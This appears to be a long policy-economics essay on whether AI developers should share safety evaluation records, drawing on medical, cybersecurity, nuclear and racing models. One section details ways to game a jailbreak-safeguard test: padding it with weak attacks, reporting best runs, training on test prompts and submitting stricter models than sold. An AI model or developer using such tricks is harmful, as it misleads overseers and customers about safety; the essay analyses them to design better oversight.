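From the late 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some medical device makers report well-known problems in periodic summaries instead of filing a separate report for each event. The FDA put the individual reports in a public database but kept the summaries in an internal one, so doctors who searched the public database saw only some of the reported events.

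Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the internal one held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA closed the programme in 2019 and released millions of old records.

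Nobody measured whether the devices' makers had spent less on safety, so the case can't show how summary reporting affects effort. It does show how summary reporting can hide failures from the people choosing a device. Surgeons couldn't penalise a stapler's maker for failures that were missing from the public count, and the low count made the staplers seem safe. A separate FDA programme, which began in 2018, also lets makers summarise some malfunctions, but it puts those summaries in the public database.

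### How a developer could tune a test to its pass mark

Suppose a model passes if its safeguard holds in at least 99% of attacks. In the pathogen example, six of 400 attacks worked, so the safeguard held in 98.5%. The developer could repair the safeguard, or it could add 200 weak attacks that are certain to fail. The safeguard would then hold in 594 of 600 attacks, or exactly 99%, and the model would pass without any change to it.

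A developer can also repeat the test and report only the best result. In the example at the start of this section, a developer 3 points below the mark has a 20% chance of passing a single test by luck. If it can report the best of three, the chance rises to 49%.

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them. It might block the six successful prompts word for word and leave the model vulnerable to slightly reworded versions. If it knows which program marks the answers, it can look for dangerous answers that the program accepts. It can also submit a version with unusually strict safeguards and sell one with looser safeguards.

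Hörner and Lambert cite a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues, who found that report cards on heart surgery made patients worse off, at least in the short run. Surgeons and hospitals could improve their figures by avoiding the sickest patients. An AI developer could likewise improve its results by leaving its most dangerous uses out of the test.

A customer who sees only "pass" can't spot the 200 weak attacks and the two discarded runs that someone with the full record could. Someone the developer doesn't control therefore needs to read the evidence and vouch for the pass mark.

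### Public grades with private evidence

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems, already combines public grades with restricted evidence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the consortium's test of how well models resist jailbreaks. MLCommons publishes each system's overall grade and its "resilience gap", the drop in its rate of safe answers under attack. It withholds the attack prompts, the code and the exact set-up of the program that judges the answers, but authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine these, along with each system's responses.

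The secrecy is partly meant to keep useful attacks away from criminals. It also makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test, because they can't train on prompts they haven't seen or search for answers that fool the judge. The contributors include staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the models they tested include Google's. Outside access so far has included one member organisation's review of how MLCommons implemented the attacks, which is a modest check given that the test relies on hidden evidence.

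The top grade, Excellent, requires unsafe answers in no more than 0.1% of cases. The other four compare a system's rate of unsafe answers with that of a fixed reference system:

| Grade | Rate of unsafe answers, relative to the reference system |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Half or less |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times |
| Fair | From one and a half times to just under three times |
| Poor | Three times or more |

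If the reference system gave unsafe answers 10% of the time, a developer that cut its own rate from 14% to 6% would stay at Good, while a cut from 16% to 14% would raise its grade from Fair to Good. The public also sees the resilience gap, which is a finer measure than the grade, so a developer in the middle of a band may still get some credit for improving.

The overall grade also weakens the incentive because it counts a dangerous answer about weapons no more heavily than a defamatory one. Each of the 11 kinds of harm supplies 24 of the original prompts. The benchmark publishes results for each kind of harm only as an average across all the systems, so customers can't tell which model is worst on weapons. Maple and colleagues have a good reason to withhold these figures for now. With 24 prompts, one answer changes a system's starting rate by about 4 percentage points, and they can't yet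 give reliable margins of error. They hope to publish more detailed results for individual systems in later versions, but expect to keep the weapons results pooled because they could be misused.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar advice from a workshop of 22 experts on estimating AI risks. The participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which high-level findings would circulate widely and trusted technical bodies would also see detailed scenarios and estimates. A recipient's legal mandate or security clearance could determine its tier. The participants also thought that an organisation should not both provide services to a developer and audit it.

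Governments face the same choice when they share test results with one another. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes share their testing standards and incident definitions by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and the results for released models. They would normally hold back results for unreleased models, because a leak could help competitors and make developers less willing to cooperate.

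These proposals mainly aim to prevent leaks and misuse, and none includes data on how it would change developers' effort. Their effect on safety investment will depend on what people in the upper tiers can do with the evidence. A technical reviewer who finds 200 weak attacks in the file can make the developer repair its safeguard only if they can withdraw the pass or tell someone who can.

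## Learning from rivals and relying on their work

A rival that receives an evaluation record can use it in its own safety work, though it can't withdraw a pass mark. In the pathogen example, a rival that received the six successful attacks might free-ride by cancelling some of its own testing, because another company had already found the weak points. Or it might try the attacks on its own model, find that five of them work, and assign more engineers to the safeguards, because the record had revealed a hazard that makes its own work more worthwhile. Sharing can do both at once, so whether spending rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

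### Two developers that protect each other

The model below is a made-up illustration. Two developers each spend *x* million dollars on safety. A developer's protection is its own *x* plus *s* times its rival's *x*, where *s* is the fraction of the rival's safety work it can use. Its chance of a failure is e to the power of minus its protection, and a failure costs it $100 million. A failure at its rival costs the developer a fraction *b* of that amount, perhaps because customers lose trust in every AI company.

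An extra million lowers a developer's own expected loss by 100 × e^(−protection) million. If some of that work also protects the rival, and the rival's failures hurt the developer, it gains a further *b* × *s* times that amount. Each developer therefore adds spending until

100 × e^(−protection) × (1 + b × s) = 1.

| Share of the rival's work a developer can use, *s* | Cost of a rival's failure, *b* | Spending by each | Chance of failure | Spending that would be best for the pair |
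|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.61 | 1% | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.07 | 1% | 3.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.22 | 0.8% | 3.61 |

Developers that share incidents can spend less on safety without becoming less safe. In the second row, each developer spends a third less than it would without sharing but is just as safe, because it still has 4.61 of protection, 1.54 of which now comes from its rival. In the third row, each developer has a reason to protect the other, so the chance of failure falls to 0.8%, although spending is still 30% lower than without sharing.

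Free-riding accounts for a small part of the fall in the second row. Two developers that cooperated fully would also cut their spending, from 4.61 to 3.34, because they would no longer pay for the same work twice. Free-riding causes the further cut to 3.07. These figures leave out harm to bystanders. Including it would raise the best level of spending in every row.

Records can also change what a developer believes about the danger. Suppose that *b* is 0 and a rival's record shows that failures are ten times as likely as both developers had thought, at any level of protection. Without that news, each would have kept spending 4.61, with a true failure chance of 10%. If both know, and each can use half of the other's work, each still spends 4.61, because the news raises spending by as much as the shared work lowers it. Each then has 6.91 of protection, which brings its chance of failure back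 to 1%. If failures were only three times as likely, each would spend 3.80, less than before, but its chance of failure would still fall from 3% to 1%. A record could also show that a danger is smaller than the developers had feared, which would give them good reason to spend less.

A developer can use more of a rival's work when their systems are similar. Gao, Zhong and Mei (2013), in *Security investment and information sharing under an alternative security breach probability function*, give the example of two firms that get more from each other's security information if both run Windows than if one switches to Linux. A jailbreak written in ordinary English may work on several companies' models with little change, but a repair that depends on one model's internal workings may be useless for another.

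### When sharing replaces investment and when it encourages it

Economists studied this problem in cybersecurity after the US government encouraged companies to set up centres for sharing information about cyberattacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on preventing a breach. In the simplest version, information from the other firm has the same effect as a firm's own spending. This is the two-developer model with *b* = 0, so spending falls and security stays the same.

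The general version assumes only that a rival's information never makes a firm's next dollar of security spending more useful. Spending then can't rise, but security can change in either direction. One of their formulas sets the chance of a breach at

1 / [(own spending + 1) × (information received + 1)].

If a breach costs 100 and each firm shares three-quarters of its work, each spends 4 instead of 9, and the chance of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. With another formula, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because its savings exceed the extra expected damage.

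Sharing lets the firm spend less and stay exactly as secure as it was before. If, at that lower level of spending, another dollar would reduce its expected losses by more than a dollar, the firm will spend that dollar and end up safer than before. If not, it will cut further and end up less safe.

Gordon and colleagues mention in a footnote that spending would rise if shared information made a firm's own spending more valuable, but they call this unrealistic. In their model, firms already know how likely a breach is at each level of spending. AI developers don't know what their tests have missed, so it is more plausible that shared information would make their own spending more valuable.

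Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can drive customers away if details of a breach leak. But customers also have more confidence in a firm that learns from its competitor, and the information makes further security investment cheaper. Sharing and investment therefore become complements, so if one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both.

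A firm in this model can gain from making its competitor's product more attractive, because the competitor raises its prices when demand grows, and the firm can then raise its own. This gain is largest when customers regard the two products as close substitutes, because such firms have the most to lose from a price war. If sharing reduced demand instead of raising it, neither firm would share anything.

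The result also weakens if security costs depend on how much a firm sells. Shared information that lowers the cost of each sale lets the competitor cut its prices, so firms have less reason to share, and they can start free-riding again. An AI developer might be more willing to share a one-off test of a model than a cheaper way to screen every customer's query. The effect on customer confidence may also be weak for AI, since customers can't see what Frontier Model Forum members share.

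Hausken (2007), in *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks*, includes the attack in the model. As the attack grows, both sharing and investment first rise and then fall. Both are also higher when an attack on one firm affects the other more. Firms that decide for themselves still free-ride. According to *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers* (2017), Hausken's work found that sharing and investment are substitutes, the opposite of Gal-Or and Ghose's result. The results differ because the models make different assumptions, and none of these models uses data to test which are right. When Gao and colleagues tried another common formula for the chance of a breach, some of Hausken's results changed drastically.

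Attackers can also move between targets. Gao and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Liu and colleagues in which firms share everything if their data is complementary, meaning an attacker gains most by having both firms' data, and share nothing if it is substitutable, meaning one firm's data is enough. For someone who wants help with a pathogen, AI models are probably close substitutes, because one model that provides it is enough. A developer that helps its rivals block an attack might therefore see more attackers try its own model.

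### Why members might stop sharing

The results so far assume that an organisation makes the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model share. When each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. A firm that shares more lets its rival spend less on safety, which leaves the firm with less to learn from that rival.

In the two-developer example with *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a developer that stopped sharing but kept receiving could cut its spending from 3.07 to 2.30, while its rival would go back to spending 4.61. The rival has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if both stop, both go back to spending 4.61. Raising *b* to 0.5 doesn't remove this incentive, because the rival replaces most of the lost protection by spending more itself.

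Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses other members actually suffer, minus a fixed sum. That sum is the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount, so members that behave well pay nothing on average. Each member then gains by protecting the others. But someone has to verify the losses, and the charge doesn't cover harm to people outside the group, which could be most of the harm from a dangerous AI model.

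Some evidence suggests that voluntary sharing was weak in practice. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told a sharing centre. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, firms may be reluctant to share because competitors can use their information without contributing any. The surveyed companies might have stayed silent for other reasons, such as fear for their reputation.

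The forum post *Openness Norms in AGI Development* is more optimistic about AI. It draws on a model by the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which sharing raises every research team's chance of eventually making a discovery without changing its chance of being first. The post argues that AI developers would likewise gain from a contract to share all safety information. This argument supports signing the contract better than it supports keeping to it because, as the post accepts, a developer might break its promise if the information would also improve a rival's model. The post suggests that enforcement may be necessary.

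Developers may also see safety knowledge as a commercial advantage. *On closed-door AI safety research*, another forum post, collects accounts from current and former staff who say leading AI companies leave some safety research unpublished. Lack of time may explain much of this. The post also cites Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), who interviewed people in the driverless-car industry. Those interviewed described safety knowledge as a competitive edge and were reluctant to share crash data.

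One possible benefit of secrecy, the post suggests, is that each company has to pay for its own safety team. In the two-developer model, this raises spending from 3.07 to 4.61 without making anyone safer, because the companies repeat each other's work. Real teams may do more than repeat work, because people are better at applying research they have done themselves.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argue in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that firms need research of their own to understand and use what others discover. Access to others' findings can therefore make a firm's own research more valuable, which is also a reason to expect a company to keep its team when others share. A rival without red-teamers would struggle to adapt the six attacks to its own model, even with a complete record of them.

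### Waiting for someone else's experiment

Safety research often has uncertain results, which gives developers a reason to wait and see what others find. In *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris describe players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one that may turn out better or worse, and who can all see each other's results. Only the player who tries the risky option bears the risk, but everyone learns from the result, so each player would prefer that someone else try it, which is known as the free-rider effect.

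Bolton and Harris also identify an encouragement effect. If a player experiments today and the results look promising, others will experiment more tomorrow, and the first player will learn from them. It may therefore experiment when it would have given up alone.

For example, a developer might be deciding whether to spend a year on a new way to detect deception by AI models. If its rivals will share their findings, it can save money by waiting for them. But if it goes first and gets good early results, other teams may start working on the method too, and it can learn from their findings. It loses this reason to go first if the other teams keep their findings private.

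The encouragement effect also occurs only when a question takes more than one result to settle. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps study a case in which a single success proves that the risky option is good. The effect disappears in this case because nobody has anything left to learn after that success. Sharing may therefore encourage long research programmes more than one-off tests that give a clear answer.

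Sharing only incidents would do little to help either kind of research. If a new detection method fails in the laboratory, there is no incident to share, and a rival may spend another year trying the same method.

### What firms do after a rival fails

Drug trials provide good evidence that companies learn from one another's failures. When a competitor abandons a drug, a company has a reason to continue with its own, since it will face less competition, but also a reason to stop, because the scientific approach may not work. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) compares changes in companies' decisions after such news with changes for projects that the news didn't affect. The reason to stop was stronger. Companies reacted most to failures in the same market and area of technology, which more than doubled their likelihood of ending their own project.

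To react in this way, companies had to know which disease the failed drug was for and how it worked, but they didn't necessarily need the full trial data. A brief report can therefore cause a large response if it identifies the technology. In this case, companies responded by spending less on doubtful projects, which may have been the right decision for patients as well as for the companies.

More detail about a rival's failure can show a company that stopping its own work would be a mistake. In December 2006, Pfizer ended a trial of torcetrapib, a drug for raising "good" cholesterol, because too many patients were dying. Merck and Roche were developing drugs that acted on the same protein, and they couldn't tell from the death count alone whether the whole approach was dangerous or only Pfizer's compound. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al.,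 2007) reported that, among about 15,000 patients, 93 had died with torcetrapib and 59 without it. The drug had also raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone, which suggested a problem with the compound itself. Merck and Roche continued, and a trial of Merck's drug in more than 30,000 patients, published in 2017, found no excess deaths.

Evidence from medical-device recalls is harder to interpret. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (2018), by George Ball, Jeffrey Macher and Ariel Stern, examines how a recall affects when the recalling company and its competitors submit new devices for approval. Timing is a poor measure of safety effort, because a competitor might either hurry to win the recalling company's customers or delay a product while it looks for the same fault.

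Research on space launches measures safety more directly, by whether later launches succeed. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), found that launch organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that lessons from failures faded more slowly than lessons from successes. The organisations learned from others' failures as well as their own. The study doesn't show how much they spent on improving, so it leaves open whether learning raised or lowered investment.

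The inquiry into the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 produced details that other engineers could use. The uncrewed rocket, carrying four satellites, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The public inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the space the software allowed. The backup navigation computer failed in the same way as the main one because it ran the same software. With that explanation, companies that reuse old software in any new machine can check for the same fault, which they couldn't do from a bare notice that the rocket had broken up.

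In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan found that US airlines had fewer later accidents when their earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes. They think varied causes push airlines to look for deeper explanations instead of simply blaming the pilot. Varied causes mainly helped airlines with specialised operations, while more diversified airlines learned more from other airlines' experience. A list that counts accidents without explaining them would omit the information about causes that seems to have helped specialised airlines.

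### What AI developers would learn from a notice or a record

A notice that another company's agents had escaped from a test could prompt a developer to check its own tests, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in 2026. The notice wouldn't include which network settings to inspect, what task the agents had, or how long they went unnoticed. Without those details, the developer would have to search everywhere and might decide too quickly that its own tests are different.

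A developer could use a full record to answer those questions, but it could also rely on the record too much. In the pathogen example, 394 attacks failed against one company's safeguards, but some of them might succeed against a rival's. A rival that skipped those attacks could miss weaknesses in its own safeguards. If all developers used the same 400 attacks, they would also miss the same weaknesses. It is therefore safer for a rival to use the record as a starting point for its own testing than as a replacement for it.

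In the two-developer model, a bare notice could lead developers to spend more than full records would and still leave them less safe. Suppose again that failures are ten times as likely as the developers had thought, and that *b* is 0. If a notice conveyed this exactly but contained nothing they could reuse, each would spend 6.91 and have a 1% chance of failure. With full records, half of which they could use, each would reach the same 1% by spending 4.61. A short notice is unlikely to convey the danger so accurately. If it led them to believe that failures were only three times as likely, each would spend 5.70, still more than with full records, and have a 3.3% chance of failure.

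## How being observed by rivals changes effort

Besides revealing weak points, a developer's records can change how rivals behave. A rival that sees the developer cutting its safety tests may cut its own. Managers who see another company doing better on the same tests may be embarrassed into catching up. A rival that learns how far ahead or behind it is may speed up or slow down. Each reaction depends on different information, so the same record can encourage safety work in one way and discourage it in another.

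### When a mutual promise holds

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement is very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men to show that each company might slow down if it could count on the others to do the same.

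Suppose two developers promise each other to run a full set of safety tests before every release. Skipping the tests once saves a developer *g*. Its rival finds out with probability *q* and then abandons the promise for good. From the next period on, the developer is worse off by *L* per period than if both had kept the promise, even after counting what it saves by no longer testing. A loss one period away counts *d* times as much as a loss today, so the later losses add up to

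dL + d²L + d³L + … = dL / (1 − d).

The developer suffers them only if its rival finds out. It therefore keeps the promise as long as

g ≤ d × q × L / (1 − d).

Skipping the tests repeatedly doesn't change this condition, because each time the developer skips them, it saves the same amount and faces the same expected loss, until the rival notices.

With *d* = 0.9 and *L* = 1, a developer will keep its promise if a shortcut would save no more than 0.45 when the chance of detection is 5%, or no more than 4.5 when it is 50%. If a shortcut saves 1, the rival needs at least an 11% chance of noticing it for the developer to keep the promise.

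Incident-only sharing gives a low *q*, because a shortcut seldom causes a serious incident soon. A developer could skip half its tests for several releases before anyone got hurt, whereas full records would show the missing tests immediately. Fuller records therefore work better for this mechanism, because a rival that has exchanged promises with a developer needs to see what the developer did. This differs from Padilla and Pagano's model, in which lenders use a default to judge ability.

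If an inspector whom both developers trust reads the records and reports only whether each ran its tests, the chance of detecting skipped tests could be nearly as high as if the rival read them itself.

### False alarms and lasting punishment

The condition assumes that the rival never mistakes bad luck for a broken promise. With incident-only sharing, it often would. In an earlier example, a careful developer had a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year and a careless one had a 20% chance. Suppose that any incident at either company ends the promise. Let *a* be the chance that it ends in a given year if both keep it, and *b* the chance if one of them breaks it. The condition becomes

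g ≤ d × (b − a) × L / (1 − d + ad).

Here *a* is 19% and *b* is 28%, so the promise holds only if savings are at most 0.30. If careful developers never had incidents, the limit would be 1.8. Even if both companies behaved perfectly, the promise would last only about five years on average.

Economists have studied this problem in cartels. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) that firms fixing prices may occasionally have to start a price war even though nobody has cheated. The parallel also helps explain why competition authorities are wary when rivals watch each other closely.

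A shorter punishment reduces the harm from false alarms but deters less. If the rival returns to the promise after three periods, the limit at a 50% chance of detection falls from 4.5 to 1.2. Full records also help here, because they can show that a developer ran its tests and was unlucky.

A developer that punishes a rival's shortcut by cutting its own tests may put the public in more danger, because two developers are then careless instead of one. Expelling the rival from an information exchange would be safer, but it would only work as a punishment if the rival valued the exchange.

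A promise also depends on developers expecting future cooperation to be valuable. If they expect one of them to win a decisive lead soon, cooperation after that would be worth little. With *d* = 0.5, the limit at a 50% chance of detection is only 0.5. Better records can't fully make up for this, since even certain detection would raise the limit only to 1.

### Grades for nuclear power plants

A rival can also influence a developer without making threats. The US nuclear industry has relied on this since 1979, when it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years. They see detailed records and interview workers, then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

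*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO's president showed these grades, by name, to the industry's assembled chief executives at an annual meeting. Executives of badly rated plants had to sit among their peers while everyone saw the results. The public doesn't see the grades. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's regulator, to keep confidential the reports INPO had voluntarily given it.

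The title of Rees's book refers to the companies' shared fate. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so every chief executive had a reason to care about the worst performer. Companies also had a financial incentive to earn good grades from INPO, because the industry's mutual insurer considered those grades when it set premiums.

Safety indicators improved greatly. The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused. The regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and published its own assessments of plants during the same years. Unplanned shutdowns also cost power companies money, so the companies had another reason to prevent them. Every company with a US nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members.

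The case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that embarrassment alone wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure may have contributed to their departure, but only after the regulator closed the plant.

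INPO could also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over several years, despite visits from INPO and inspections by the regulator.

AI developers could copy the arrangement by letting a trusted body read their full records and show only grades to the chief executives. But the developers would find it harder to be candid than the power companies did. Most US power companies had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so a company that admitted a weakness to another didn't risk losing customers to it. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff.

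### Surgeons who learned how they compared

Report cards on surgeons provide better evidence that comparison itself can change effort. A surgeon may improve after a poor report to avoid losing patients, or because the surgeon wants to do the job well. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) separated these motives using report cards on heart surgery in Pennsylvania.

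He estimated how patients' choices responded to the report cards, and from that, how much each surgeon stood to gain financially from better results. He then measured how surgeons responded to information that was new to them but unrelated to patient demand. This response was four times as large as their response to the financial incentive.

The surgeons already knew how many of their patients had died. The report cards added a comparison with other surgeons, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Similarly, an AI developer knows how often attacks broke its own safeguards but may not know whether this is unusual. Grades from a common test would help it find out, and developers could compare them without seeing each other's transcripts. A list of serious incidents would help little, because most developers would have none or one.

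A surgeon can take more care in the next operation, but a researcher at an AI company who is embarrassed by a poor grade may not control the budget or the release date. A comparison is more likely to raise spending if it reaches the people who do, as INPO's grades did. Kolstad's result came from Pennsylvania's public report cards, so it doesn't show that a private comparison among rivals would work equally well.

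Comparison can also lead the best performers to reduce their effort. Wesley Schultz and colleagues, in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), told Californian households how their electricity use compared with the neighbourhood average. Heavy users cut back, but light users used more unless the message also included a smiling face to show approval. A developer that spends 12% of its research computing power on safety might likewise cut that share if it learned that its rivals spend 4%. Comparing each company with a fixed standard as well as with its rivals could reduce this risk.

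### When knowing a rival's position makes a race riskier

Records can also reveal how close a rival is to building a better model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) shows how this could make developers less careful.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can get ahead by taking less care. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

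Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To win, the next team would have to lower its safety level to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore keep its place only if its own safety level is no higher than

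s = Δ / e.

If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. A leader that is only 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80%. A leader therefore takes more risk when it knows a rival is close behind.

The table applies their formulas to two teams. A larger *μ* means that capability matters more to winning and skimping on safety matters less.

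| Conditions | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest in every row when developers don't know even their own capabilities, but they learn these from their own tests, so a disclosure rule can only affect whether capabilities stay private or are shared. Sharing makes the race more dangerous in the top two rows and safer in the bottom one, where teams mind losing less and can gain a lot by taking risks. There, a weak team that can't see its rival's capabilities cuts safety sharply, while a team that can see it has a clear lead doesn't need to.

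Emery-Xu, Park and Trager question the model's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research is uncertain, and a developer with slightly better technology may still come second, so they add a measure of how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably greater capability leads to victory. When luck matters enough, a team gains too little from cutting safety to justify the risk, and the race is perfectly safe whatever the teams know. As the race becomes more decisive, it is at first most dangerous when teams know only their own capabilities. Public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

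Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies regularly publish capability results and still invest heavily in safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't predict. This is only weak evidence that the race isn't very decisive, because companies may invest in safety for many other reasons. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

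In a version of the model where the losing team's carelessness also contributes to the danger, a team that is behind takes more care, because its choices matter even if it loses. But each team also gets less of the benefit of its own care, which leads to free-riding. This second effect is larger, so the expected risk rises overall.

Little data exists on how developers behave when they learn where they stand relative to rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind, which suggests that a shared incident record may do the most harm when developers learn from it that they are losing. An idealised experiment can't show how strongly real companies would react.

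### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice, so it can't respond if a rival becomes more careful. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Advancing brings a firm more profit and takes some from its rival, but it also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Only the more advanced firm creates this risk, and only while it is still advancing.

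If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point, the danger becomes large enough that a firm would rather stop than move further ahead of a rival that had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither continues past that point.

The outcome can change if the news takes time to arrive, because a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps racing and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms can end up racing forever because neither gains by stopping first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this happens when news takes more than 15 periods on average. That is a very long delay, since a firm that keeps advancing has a 63% chance of causing a disaster in each period. In this example, even slow reporting would be enough to prevent endless racing if each firm trusted the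 other to respond.

Trust matters much more in the same example. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. The results then depend on the average delay in an unexpected way:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen between two firms that would be willing to stop |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 periods | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
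| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 periods | Both may stop at once, and the chance that they race forever has an upper limit |

Faster news reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. A modest improvement in reporting can therefore make it impossible for the firms to stop together, before a larger improvement makes it possible again.

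Rivals can't learn about a pause from reports that cover only incidents. The full record in the pathogen example would show the three-week delay, though perhaps only after it had ended. To slow down together, developers would need a way to confirm a pause while it was happening, such as an inspector who could see how they were using their computers.

Real pauses are also easier to reverse than the ones in this model. Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on the race no longer applies if a firm can restart. The threat of restarting could then either support an earlier stop or prolong the race.

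### Sharing findings is different from monitoring spending

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that publishing everything about capabilities would slow the race to the pace that developers would choose together. This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the results differ because Gan assumes that developers publish their discoveries as well as how capable their models are.

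Gan models three developers while AI systems take over more and more AI research. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. Each developer counts only its own third of the extra danger. As a result, a racing developer will accept another month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they acted together.

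In the main example, racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule set in their joint interest would extend the time to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. If developers published every capability finding immediately, they would all advance together. None could win the prize by speeding up, and each would bear the full danger added by its own research, so they would choose the slower pace even without a rule.

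Gan distinguishes this from publishing safety findings and from monitoring or enforcing safety spending, neither of which removes the reward for arriving first. If a rule raised the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But developers would also raise the share they spend on capabilities from 50% to 75%, because safer models make speed less risky.

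Gan calculates that a quarter more knowledge from safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 63% if developers kept to their original speed. Because they would speed up in response, it would fall only to 66%. Gan doesn't calculate the effect of publishing safety findings, but sharing them might work similarly, making each developer safer while also encouraging it to delay less for the sake of safety.

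Gan expects the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 to have the same limitation. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict how fast they develop their models. Audits could still lower risk by raising safety effort.

These figures illustrate the argument and don't forecast the risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. Publication would work less well in practice than in the model, because developers could publish late or hold back their best work, and foreign competitors could use whatever the developers released.

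Gan also finds that a voluntary promise to slow down would fail, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. But in his model, developers choose their pace once and can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. The condition at the start of this section suggests that some promises might hold if developers could monitor each other and respond.

### How evaluation records reveal capabilities

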